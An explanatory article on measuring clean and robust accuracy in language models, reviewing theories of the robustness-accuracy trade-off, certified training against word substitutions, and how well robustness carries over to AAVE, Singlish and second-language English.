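# Clean and robust accuracy in language models, and how well robustness carries over to non-standard varieties of English

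## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and varieties of English

A language model is a program that learns patterns of wording from large collections of text. Developers then train it further for particular tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or deciding whether a film review is favourable. Most of the text they train and test on is in Standard English, the codified variety, usually in its American form. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving right answers when the wording of its input changes but the right answer does not. Researchers have mostly studied robustness with artificial changes such as typos, synonyms and altered word endings. English also varies naturally, because people learnt it as a second language or grew up with a regional or ethnic form of it. It is an open question whether training models to handle the artificial changes helps these people, and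 how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary text.

*It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) uses a program called Morpheus to change a sentence's inflections, the word forms that mark tense, number and the like. Morpheus picks the inflections that most increase a model's error. It changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A speaker of African American Vernacular English might write "When the suspended team scheduled to return?" (an invented example), since that variety lets speakers leave out *is*. All three versions have the same answer, so a model given the passage should return the same date each time. One question-answering model answered "2018" to the original and "no answer" to the version Morpheus changed.

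### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test items that a model gets right. For a model f and n items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ,

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

For robustness the tester must also say which changes count. A perturbation is a change to an input that is meant to leave the correct answer as it was, and the perturbation set B(x) holds every version of x that the test allows, x itself included. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, build the set word by word: each position in the text has a list of permitted substitutes, with the original word on the list, and B(x) contains every combination. Robust accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right on every version in the set:

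robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over x̃ in B(xᵢ) of 1[f(x̃) = yᵢ].

The minimum makes this a strict measure, since a model fails an item if it answers even one of a million versions incorrectly. Each set includes the original item, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Enlarging the set can lower robust accuracy but never raise it, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which versions the set contains.

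A perturbation is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, but it doesn't always do so. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), cites work which found that a significant portion of the examples from several existing perturbation methods had changed the correct answer or left human raters in disagreement about it. A model marked wrong on such an example may have read it correctly.

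A model's robust accuracy can be much lower than both its clean accuracy and its average perturbed accuracy. In an invented example, a test has ten sentences, each with four rewordings. The model gets all five wordings of sentences 1 to 6 right. On each of sentences 7, 8 and 9, it gets the original right and one rewording wrong. On sentence 10, it gets the original and one rewording wrong. Its clean accuracy is therefore 90% (9 of 10 originals), and its average perturbed accuracy is also 90% (36 of 40 rewordings). Its robust accuracy is only 60%, because it gets every wording right for just 6 sentences. Robust accuracy can't be calculated from the other two figures, because if all four wrong rewordings had been of sentence 10, those figures would be the same but robust accuracy would be 90%.

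Papers define "robust accuracy" differently. Wang and colleagues define it as expected accuracy on test data from a changed distribution, which is an average. If the changed data were the 40 rewordings, the model above would have a robust accuracy of 90% under their definition and 60% under the stricter definition of Jia and colleagues. The stricter definition is used from here on.

### Why the true figure lies between two bounds

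A tester can try every rewording of a sentence that has only four, but this becomes impossible with real texts because the choices at each word multiply. A text of 100 words with only two options per word has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰. Jia and colleagues counted the permitted versions of reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews for testing whether a model can tell praise from criticism. The median was 10³¹ and the maximum was 10²⁷¹. Testing every version of the median review at a billion versions a second would take about 300 trillion years.

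Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. For the upper bound, they run an attack, a procedure that searches for a version of the text that the model gets wrong. Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. If the search finds an error, the model is not robust on that item, but a search that finds none may have missed one among the versions it didn't try. Accuracy under attack, the share of items on which the search finds no error, is thus an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better search can lower this bound but not raise it.

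From below comes certified accuracy, the share of items for which a proof shows that no permitted version causes an error. One way to obtain such a proof is to compute interval bounds, ranges wide enough to contain every value that any permitted version could produce inside the network. The proof can fail for an item on which the model is in fact robust, because the ranges may be wider than they need to be. Hence

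certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

In the invented test, the true robust accuracy is 60%. An attack that misses the bad rewording of sentence 9 would give an estimate of 70%, and a method that can prove robustness for only five of the six robust sentences would give 50%.

The narrower that bracket is, the more it tells a reader about robust accuracy. For one network that Jia and colleagues trained with interval bounds, the two figures on 1,000 reviews were 74.2% and 75.0%, so robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. They also trained the same kind of network with data augmentation, which adds perturbed copies of the training items without choosing the perturbations to fool the model. The figures for that network were 0.3% and 35.2%. The true value could be almost anywhere in that range, and 35.2% is only the most favourable estimate of the model's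 robustness. Many studies report only accuracy under attack, so their figures are too high by an unknown amount, and a weak attack makes a model look robust.

### Ways of stating a loss

"Loss" can mean the drop in one model's accuracy when its input changes, or the drop in clean accuracy that developers accept when they train a model to be robust. The usual training methods for robustness are data augmentation, training for certified robustness, and adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbations chosen to raise its error. The table compares three invented models.

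| Model | Clean | Robust | Points lost | Relative decrease | Clean gap to ordinary model | Robust gap to ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 70% | 12 | 15% | −8 points | +10 points |
| Weak model | 55% | 50% | 5 | 9% | −35 points | −10 points |

Points lost are the clean score minus the perturbed score. Relative decrease divides that difference by the clean score. By both measures the weak model looks the most robust of the three because its clean score is so low, even though it is the least accurate on both clean and perturbed text. Only a comparison with an ordinarily trained model shows how much accuracy adversarial training gained on perturbed text and lost on clean text. If clean accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, the loss is 8 points, or a relative decrease of about 9%, but the error rate rises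 from 10% to 18%, an increase of 80%.

Tan and colleagues report relative decrease because their models start from different clean scores. Under the inflection attack, a question-answering model fell from 78.67 to 53.94 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. A translation model fell from 40.83 to 17.31 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Each lost about 24 points, but the relative decreases are 31% and 58%. Points on such different scales are hardly comparable, so the relative decrease is fairer here, but on its own it doesn't show how good the model was before the attack.

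For varieties of English, the corresponding measure is the variety gap, a model's score on Standard English items minus its score on the same items in another variety. Measuring it requires a parallel test set, which holds each item in two or more varieties with the same correct answer. For example, the benchmark *VALUE* (2022) scores models on a test in Standard English and on versions of it in African American Vernacular English. The gap can shrink without any improvement for speakers of the other variety. If training moves a model from 90% on Standard English and 80% on the other variety to 84% and 80%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4 only because the Standard English score fell.

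### Varieties of English

A variety is any form of English that a group of speakers shares. World Englishes are the varieties established in different countries and communities, such as Indian or Singapore English. L2 English is English written or spoken by people whose first language is a different one. Tan and colleagues cite an estimate that two thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, have a different first language.

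African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many linguists call African American English, is the native variety of some African Americans and a second variety for others. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on it, part of an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, gives these features among many:

- Speakers may leave out forms of *be*: "Sue runnin" for "Sue is running".
- Verbs generally take no -s in the third person, and possessors usually take none either: "Sue eat apples", "Sue book".
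- An uninflected *be* marks what happens habitually: "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, and it need not be true that she is singing now.

These forms follow rules that a speaker can break. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in this variety, but the same sentence about one particular pool is not, because a pool cannot be somewhere only from time to time. Speakers also use optional forms at typical rates. *AAVE in California* (Rickford, 2015) reviews a Los Angeles study in which speakers left out *are* in 50 of 61 possible places (82%) and *is* in 79 of 272 (29%).

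Colloquial Singapore English, or Singlish, grew out of contact between English, Malay and several Chinese languages. Speakers add particles such as *lah* to mark attitude. They put *already* at the end of a sentence to show that something has come about, a use that *A syntactic universal in a contact language* (Erlewine, 2023) traces to a Chinese particle. They often leave the -s off a verb, as in "He know Mary", but Lee (2021) marks "John regrets that he know Mary" as ungrammatical in Singlish. The variety is regular enough that Chow and Bond (2022) built a computational grammar of it in *Singlish Where Got Rules One?*. According to APiCS Online, Singlish lies on a continuum that runs up to Standard English, and Singaporeans mix the levels, even in the classroom, so the same person may write differently to a friend and to an examiner.

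L2 English is less uniform. Second-language speakers may leave off a past-tense -ed or a plural -s in one sentence and supply it in the next. Those whose first language has no articles often omit *a* and *the*. Speakers of the same first language share some of these patterns, and in countries such as Pakistan the patterns have developed into a variety with its own norms. Learner English also contains errors that the writer would correct on a second reading or has not yet learned to avoid. Whether a form is an error depends on the variety the writer is aiming at. For example, "She know the answer" is ordinary grammar in AAVE but a mistake in a Standard English exam.

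Much of the work on simulating varieties draws on the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English. *eWAVE 3.0*, by Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, covers 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties, of which 26 are English-based pidgins and creoles. For each variety, an expert rated each feature as A (pervasive or obligatory), B (neither pervasive nor extremely rare), C (extremely rare) or D (absent). Habitual *be* in Rural African American Vernacular English, for example, is rated B. A program that generates text from these ratings has to turn them into frequencies, and a B could stand for 29% for one form or 82% for another. In their *Introduction* to the atlas, Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret warn that most ratings reflect one expert's judgement and that a profile is unlikely to match any particular group of speakers perfectly. The atlas also describes spontaneous speech, while language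 models mostly receive writing. Its second-language entries are limited to varieties used within a community, such as Nigerian or Indian English, and so exclude the English of a student in a German classroom.

### The worst wording and the usual wording

An attack searches for wording on which a model fails, whether or not anyone would write it, whereas speakers write the wording that is usual for them. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) makes a corresponding distinction between average-case and worst-case tests. An average-case test takes the mean score over versions of an input, which requires data on how often each form occurs in real use. A worst-case test takes the lowest score, so it only requires knowing which forms are possible.

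If an item's perturbation set contains every wording a group of speakers would use for that item, their average result on it cannot be lower than the worst result in the set. When this is true of every item, the model's accuracy for the group is at least its robust accuracy. The main attraction of worst-case robustness for speakers of non-standard varieties is that this bound holds however often they use each wording, so nobody has to measure their usage first.

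Robust accuracy is a lower bound on each group's accuracy, and it can be well below what most speakers experience. Suppose that the four rewordings in the invented test are the usual wordings of four groups of speakers. If each group's wording accounts for one of the four errors, every group gets 90%. If all four errors fall on one group's wording, that group gets 60% and the other three get 100%. Average perturbed accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 60% in both cases, so neither measure distinguishes them. Robust accuracy does show that some group could get as little as 60%, but not whether any group does.

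Robust accuracy guarantees nothing about wordings outside the perturbation set. Word substitutions and changes of inflection keep the number of words the same, so they can't turn "Sue is singing" into "Sue singing" or add *already* or *lah* to the end of a sentence. A model could have a robust accuracy of 100% against every such change and still fail on all of these forms. A single form that the perturbations can't produce puts the whole text outside the set, and longer texts have more places for one to occur. If robust accuracy is 75% and the set contains only 40% of the wordings a group would use for each item, the guaranteed minimum accuracy for that group drops to 30%.

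Changing an inflection can also change what a sentence means to speakers of a variety. For example, "Sue is singing" can become "Sue be singing", which to a speaker of AAVE means that Sue sings habitually, so the right answer to "Is Sue singing now?" may change. Training a model to treat the two sentences as equivalent would teach it to misread the variety. Tan and colleagues, in their paper on reliability testing, doubt that anyone could guarantee in practice that every generated example falls within the range of real African American English.

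A model may do well on forms that were in no perturbation set if what it learnt from the artificial changes carries over. The definitions don't determine whether it does. In 2021, Wang and colleagues described this transfer between artificial and natural variation as relatively underexplored. The one large comparison they cite, which used images, found that robustness to artificial changes brought little or no benefit under natural ones.

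## Theories of why robustness can cost accuracy

Training a model to withstand perturbations often lowers its clean accuracy. Four papers from 2018 to 2020 give the main explanations, which differ on whether the drop comes from the data, in which case no training method could avoid it, or from how people train models. The experiments in all four papers used images, where a perturbation usually changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε, so the explanations need some adapting to apply to text.

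### Many weak cues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a classifier can't become robust without losing accuracy. The classifier has to predict from an item's features whether its class is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +η for class +1 or −η for class −1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the class only about 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has the correct sign more than 99% of the time, because the random variation cancels out, so a highly accurate classifier has to rely on them.

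Suppose an attacker may shift every feature by up to ε = 2η, here 0.06. This barely affects the strong feature, which would have to move from +1 to −1. But it can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and their average then points to the wrong class more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against such an attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

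robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

These limits come from the items on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. In ordinary data they disagree on about 5% of items, and the weak features are right. Under attack they disagree on about 95% of items, and the strong feature is right. A classifier can't distinguish the two cases, because the shifted weak features look exactly like ordinary ones from the other class. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of the disagreements, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that always follows the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. More training data wouldn't help, since the limit applies to every classifier.

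In a film review, an explicit verdict such as "I hated it" would be a strong cue, and dozens of slight preferences for one word over another would be weak cues. An attacker who may swap every word for a synonym can reverse many weak cues at once. If text works like this, the accuracy lost to robustness should grow with the number of words the attacker may change, and the loss should persist however large the training set is.

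### Errors near the boundary

A classifier's decision boundary divides the inputs that get one answer from those that get another. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use it to split robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of items that the model gets right but that are close enough to the boundary for a permitted perturbation to push them across. In the invented ten-sentence test above, clean error is 10% and boundary error is 30%, so robust error is 40%.

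The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't show that lowering one part must raise the other. Zhang and colleagues built an example in which lowering one does raise the other. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier has a clean error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because a permitted change can move any input into a neighbouring stripe. The most robust classifier gives every input the same answer, and its error is 50% on both measures.

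From this analysis they derived a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average over the training items of

φ(f(x) · y) + max over x̃ in B(x) of φ(f(x) · f(x̃)/λ).

Here f(x) is a score whose sign is the model's answer, y is the correct class, and φ is a penalty that shrinks as its input grows. The first term penalises wrong answers on the original items. The second penalises the model for answering an original item and its worst perturbed version differently. A smaller λ puts more weight on keeping those two answers the same.

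Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on robustness, 1/λ, when training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 added only 6 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the whole range, which they attributed to the task being easier.

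For text, this account predicts that robustness reduces accuracy more when ordinary texts lie closer to texts with a different answer. The loss should be small for telling praise from criticism but larger for predicting star ratings, because swapping "good" for "great" may change the correct rating from four stars to five.

### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that people don't notice the perturbations used on images. Humans are therefore both accurate and robust, so a rule with no trade-off exists. They show that training on perturbed examples can still raise clean error, even when every perturbed example is labeled correctly and the true rule makes no errors.

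The setting is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The model has more weights than training examples, which means that many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and training selects the set with the smallest weights. In an invented example, the true weights are (4, 0, 4) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 4. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 4), which are wrong by 4 on the first feature and right on the other two.

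Adding a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 4, means the first two weights must add up to 4. The smallest such pair is 2 and 2, so the model is now wrong by 2 on each of the first two features. Clean error is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature varies in ordinary data. If that factor is 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, the extra example raises clean error from 1 × 16 + 10 × 0 = 16 to 1 × 4 + 10 × 4 = 44.

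Something similar could happen with words. Suppose a favourable review contains "excellent movie" and its perturbed copy contains "sublime picture". The model learns that the new words together indicate praise, and counts each as partial evidence of it. "Picture" is neutral, but it is much more common than "sublime", so the mistake affects many ordinary reviews.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm disappears once the training examples vary enough to determine every weight. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They also prove that, in linear regression, a method called robust self-training can remove the harm by using unlabelled data. The method trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large unlabelled collection, then trains a robust model on all the data. With unlimited unlabelled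 data, the robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

In practice, adding unlabelled data closed only part of the gap in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 95.2% and adversarial training 87.3%. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images reached 91.8%, and it raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary model given the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so with equal data the gap was still 4.6 points. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, however, adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy (95.0%, against 94.6% with ordinary training).

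If this explanation holds for text, the loss of accuracy should be largest for tasks with few labelled examples, and adding unlabelled text, which is plentiful, should reduce it. The proofs apply only to perturbations that never change the correct answer, and Raghunathan and colleagues list synonym replacement as one of these.

### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the cost comes from training methods. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel. On CIFAR-10, attackers can usually change each pixel by up to ε = 0.031, and the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. In all four datasets they examined, images of different classes were more than 2ε apart after they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

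If classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for perturbations up to r. An item moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so picking the nearest class gives the right answer. Yang and colleagues prove this with a function of these distances that changes only gradually around each item.

The models they trained fell well short of this. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but only 83.5% on unseen ones, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. The robust models fitted their training data, unlike some certified models of text, which underfit, but they generalised less well to new images. Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, dropout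 raised the clean accuracy of robust self-training from 92.4% to 95.2%, close to the 96.7% of ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best robust model with dropout reached 86.4%, still more than 7 points below ordinary training.

The argument also applies to text if "far apart" means that no text is a permitted version of two items with different answers. A model could then give every version the answer of its original and always be right. Long film reviews easily meet this condition under word substitution, because two reviews rarely have the same length, and even more rarely have interchangeable words at every position. Short questions that differ in one ending may not meet it.

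### What would settle the dispute

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the cost may be inherent in the data, but Yang and colleagues disagree. Their theorems are both correct but rest on different assumptions. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap because the weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, so almost any values of these features could come from either class. Yang and colleagues reply that classes of real images don't overlap like this, and that attackers normally use perturbations much smaller than the distance between classes.

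However, Yang and colleagues' measurements don't rule out the opposing account. In the task above, with its 10,000 weak features and an ε of 0.06, two items of opposite classes lie within 2ε of each other only if every feature differs by less than 0.12. The chance of that is about 7% for a single weak feature and practically zero for all 10,000. Any sample from this task would therefore pass their test, even though a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't have a robust accuracy above 19%. A rule that is accurate and robust on every item in the sample exists, but finding it requires seeing the test items in advance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on samples don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution.

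A better test is to increase the training data. An inherent loss of accuracy should persist, while one caused by limited data should shrink towards zero. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues instead found a loss that shrank as data grew. Both findings could be part of the same pattern. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) in which the loss first grows and then disappears if the attacker is weak, but persists if the attacker is strong enough to change the right answer.

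Two proofs from October 2026 also reach different conclusions under different assumptions. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow classifiers of any shape. They show that the boundary of the most robust classifier stays within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. This favours the view that the cost is avoidable when perturbations are small. But their result for finite data needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, an ε of 0.1 and a mid-range value of their exponent, it needs about 10²⁰ examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified form of the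 network behind language models. It proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

The most direct evidence that robustness need not reduce accuracy would be a trained model that matches the best ordinary models on unseen items and also withstands attack. Changes in training have reduced the loss of accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that weaker perturbations on the training images nearest the decision boundary improved clean accuracy and had almost no effect on robustness, so at least that part of the loss came from the training method.

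### The gap in image models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary image models. The robust models were all 186 from four rankings in RobustBench, a public benchmark of models trained to withstand attacks. None matched the best ordinary model on the same images, and the ten most robust models in each ranking trailed it by an average of 6 to 21 points.

| Images and permitted change | Robust models | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Same, ten most robust | Mean gap to ordinary model of same design |
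|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −5.9 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of up to 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −21.2 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, each pixel by up to 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −13.1 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairest estimate of how much robust training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones. It covers only the 90 robust models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same design. When he also allowed similar designs, a few robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. He didn't retrain the models under identical conditions. The newest robust model dates from 2024, so the figures may miss recent progress.

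The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' theory would explain this by more boundaries between classes, and Raghunathan and colleagues' by fewer training images per class. The benchmark shows that the loss of accuracy is common and often large, but it can't show which explanation is right.

### Perturbations that change the answer

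Changing a pixel's value by 0.03 almost never changes what an image shows, but even the smallest edit to a sentence changes a whole character, and a single word ending can affect the meaning. Suppose a passage says that Rossi coached a team until 2015 and that Silva coaches it now. "Who coaches the team?" and "Who coached the team?" differ only in the verb's ending but have different answers. If the perturbation set contains every inflection of the verb, a model that counts as robust on the first question must answer "Silva" to both, so it gets the second wrong.

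This causes a loss of accuracy that more data or better training cannot remove. Suppose 40 of 1,000 ordinary test questions form 20 pairs that differ only in tense and have different answers. A model that ignores tense gives both questions in a pair the same answer, so it gets at least 20 questions wrong and loses at least 2 points of clean accuracy. The same applies to number ("Which player scored?" and "Which players scored?") and to any other signal that the perturbations can alter. When perturbations change the correct answer, the classes are no longer far apart in Yang and colleagues' sense, and the perturbed examples no longer have the correct labels that Raghunathan and colleagues assume.

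Replacing words with synonyms carries the same risk. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, point out that replacing "race" with "competition" changes the meaning of "the whole race of human kind", though they cite human evaluations in which most synonym attacks kept the original meaning and label. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers judged substitutions both as isolated word pairs and within a text. Ratings for an attack that takes its synonyms from the dictionary WordNet were lower in context, because the synonym often fitted a different sense of the word.

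Whether a substitution is acceptable also depends on the task. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) counts an altered text as valid if people would still give it the original label. By that standard, "good" can replace "superb" when the task is to tell praise from criticism, but perhaps not when the task is to predict a star rating. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes the stricter test of asking people whether the change preserves the meaning. It warns that people may call two sentences "similar" just because they differ by a few words.

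This kind of damage may not show up in clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, randomly replacing words with synonyms during training. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which should leave the answer the same, and with a single antonym, which should usually change it. An antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer.

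| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, random synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, random synonyms | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |

BERT lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, but it failed to respond to more of the changes that altered the right answer. An ordinary test set contains few pairs of sentences that differ by one decisive word, so this failure barely affects clean accuracy. The antonym figures are somewhat rough, because an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had found the same pattern in images, including small changes that led human labellers to choose a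 different class but didn't change the answer of a model with certified robustness.

The damage isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to treat a text and its synonym-substituted version as alike, and a text and its antonym-substituted version as different. Antonym attacks then succeeded only 34.3% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84.7%. Synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, a lower rate than with ordinary training but much higher than with training on synonyms alone.

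For inflections, the loss in clean accuracy depends on whether other words carry the same information. In "she walks", the -s repeats what "she" already shows, so a model can ignore it with almost no loss. Speakers of AAVE and Singlish often leave out this -s, so a model could become more robust to their usage without losing clean accuracy. In "they walked", however, the -ed may be the only sign of past time, and a second-language writer may omit it and still mean the past. To handle this writer's usage and keep its clean accuracy, a model should treat "walked" as past and "walk" as possibly present or past. Training on perturbations that swap the two forms freely would instead teach it to ignore the ending. An experiment that removes inflection information, described under "Attacks that imitate learner and dialect grammar", gives evidence of how much such endings matter.

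## Certified training against word substitutions

The clearest measurement of how much accuracy text models lose when trained for robustness comes from 2019 experiments by Jia and colleagues, who trained models to withstand word substitutions. They used small networks that large pretrained models such as BERT have since replaced, so the figures are partly out of date. They are still useful because the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are close, so a weak attack can't explain the gain in robustness.

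### Interval bound propagation

The method starts from a list of permitted substitutes for each word. Jia and colleagues used up to eight of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to keep antonyms apart. For testing, Jia and colleagues also removed any substitute that made the text much less probable according to a language model.

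A network represents each word as a vector, so a word and its substitutes form a small cluster of points. Interval bound propagation finds the smallest box that contains these points, then calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the values that anything in the box could produce. Each layer's bounds depend only on those of the layer before, so there is no need to check every combination of substitutes.

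In an invented example, a review consists of the word "good", which can be replaced with "great" or "nice". Each word has a vector of two numbers, and the network is a single linear layer whose score is positive for a favourable review.

| Word | Vector | Score (2 × first − 1 × second − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| great | (3, 2) | 3.5 |
| nice | (2, 0) | 3.5 |

The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 0 to 2 in the second. To calculate the lowest score, the method uses the low end of the first number, because its weight is positive, and the high end of the second, because its weight is negative, which gives 2 × 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. The highest score is 2 × 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 5.5. The range includes negative scores, so the proof fails even though the network is right on all three words. The lowest score comes from the corner (1, 2), where there is no word.

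Other layers need different rules. For an increasing function, the method applies the function to both ends of the range. For a product of two uncertain values, it multiplies each end of one range by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. Jia and colleagues used such rules to extend the method to LSTMs, which read a text word by word, and to attention, the main component of transformers such as BERT.

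The last step turns the range of scores into a bound on the loss, the penalty that training minimises. A common loss for a favourable review with score s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the example, this is 0.47 for "good" itself, and the lowest possible score of −0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.97. Certified training minimises the sum over the training items of

(1 − κ) · loss + κ · upper bound on the loss.

Setting κ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 trains on the bound alone. Jia and colleagues set κ to 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for the inference task described below.

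With κ = 0.8, the objective in the example is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.87. Changing the second weight from −1 to −0.5 lowers it to 0.44. The scores now range from 0.5 to 5.5, which proves that the network is right on all three words. But the network also makes less use of the second number in every other review. If that number helps distinguish praise from criticism there, clean accuracy falls, even though the network was already robust in this example before the change.

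Training can also make the boxes fit better. Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer between the fixed word vectors and the box calculation, so that the network could learn a new arrangement of the vectors. Without this layer, they couldn't train a convolutional network (CNN), which reads a text in short overlapping stretches, to a certified accuracy above 52.2%.

### The measured cost

Jia and colleagues tested the method on classifying IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, a test of whether a second sentence follows from a first. In SNLI, the attacker may change only the second sentence. The bag-of-words model in the table ignores word order. Data augmentation added four randomly perturbed copies of each training item.

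| Task and model | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, CNN | Data augmentation | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, CNN | Certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag-of-words | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag-of-words | Data augmentation | – | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag-of-words | Certified | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

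On IMDB, certified training raised accuracy under attack by 67 points and lowered clean accuracy by 8. Users whose reviews are never attacked see only the rise in error rate, from 11% to 19%. On SNLI, clean accuracy fell by 4 points. Data augmentation came within 7 points of certified training under attack on SNLI, probably because the sentences are short and have far fewer permitted versions.

Jia and colleagues traced the trade-off on IMDB by varying the maximum κ from 0.01 to 1 and the number of augmented copies from 1 to 64. Certified training gave much higher accuracy under attack than even the best augmented models, but reduced clean accuracy somewhat. Extra copies gave some robustness, but the gap is unsurprising because even 64 copies are a tiny fraction of a typical review's permitted versions.

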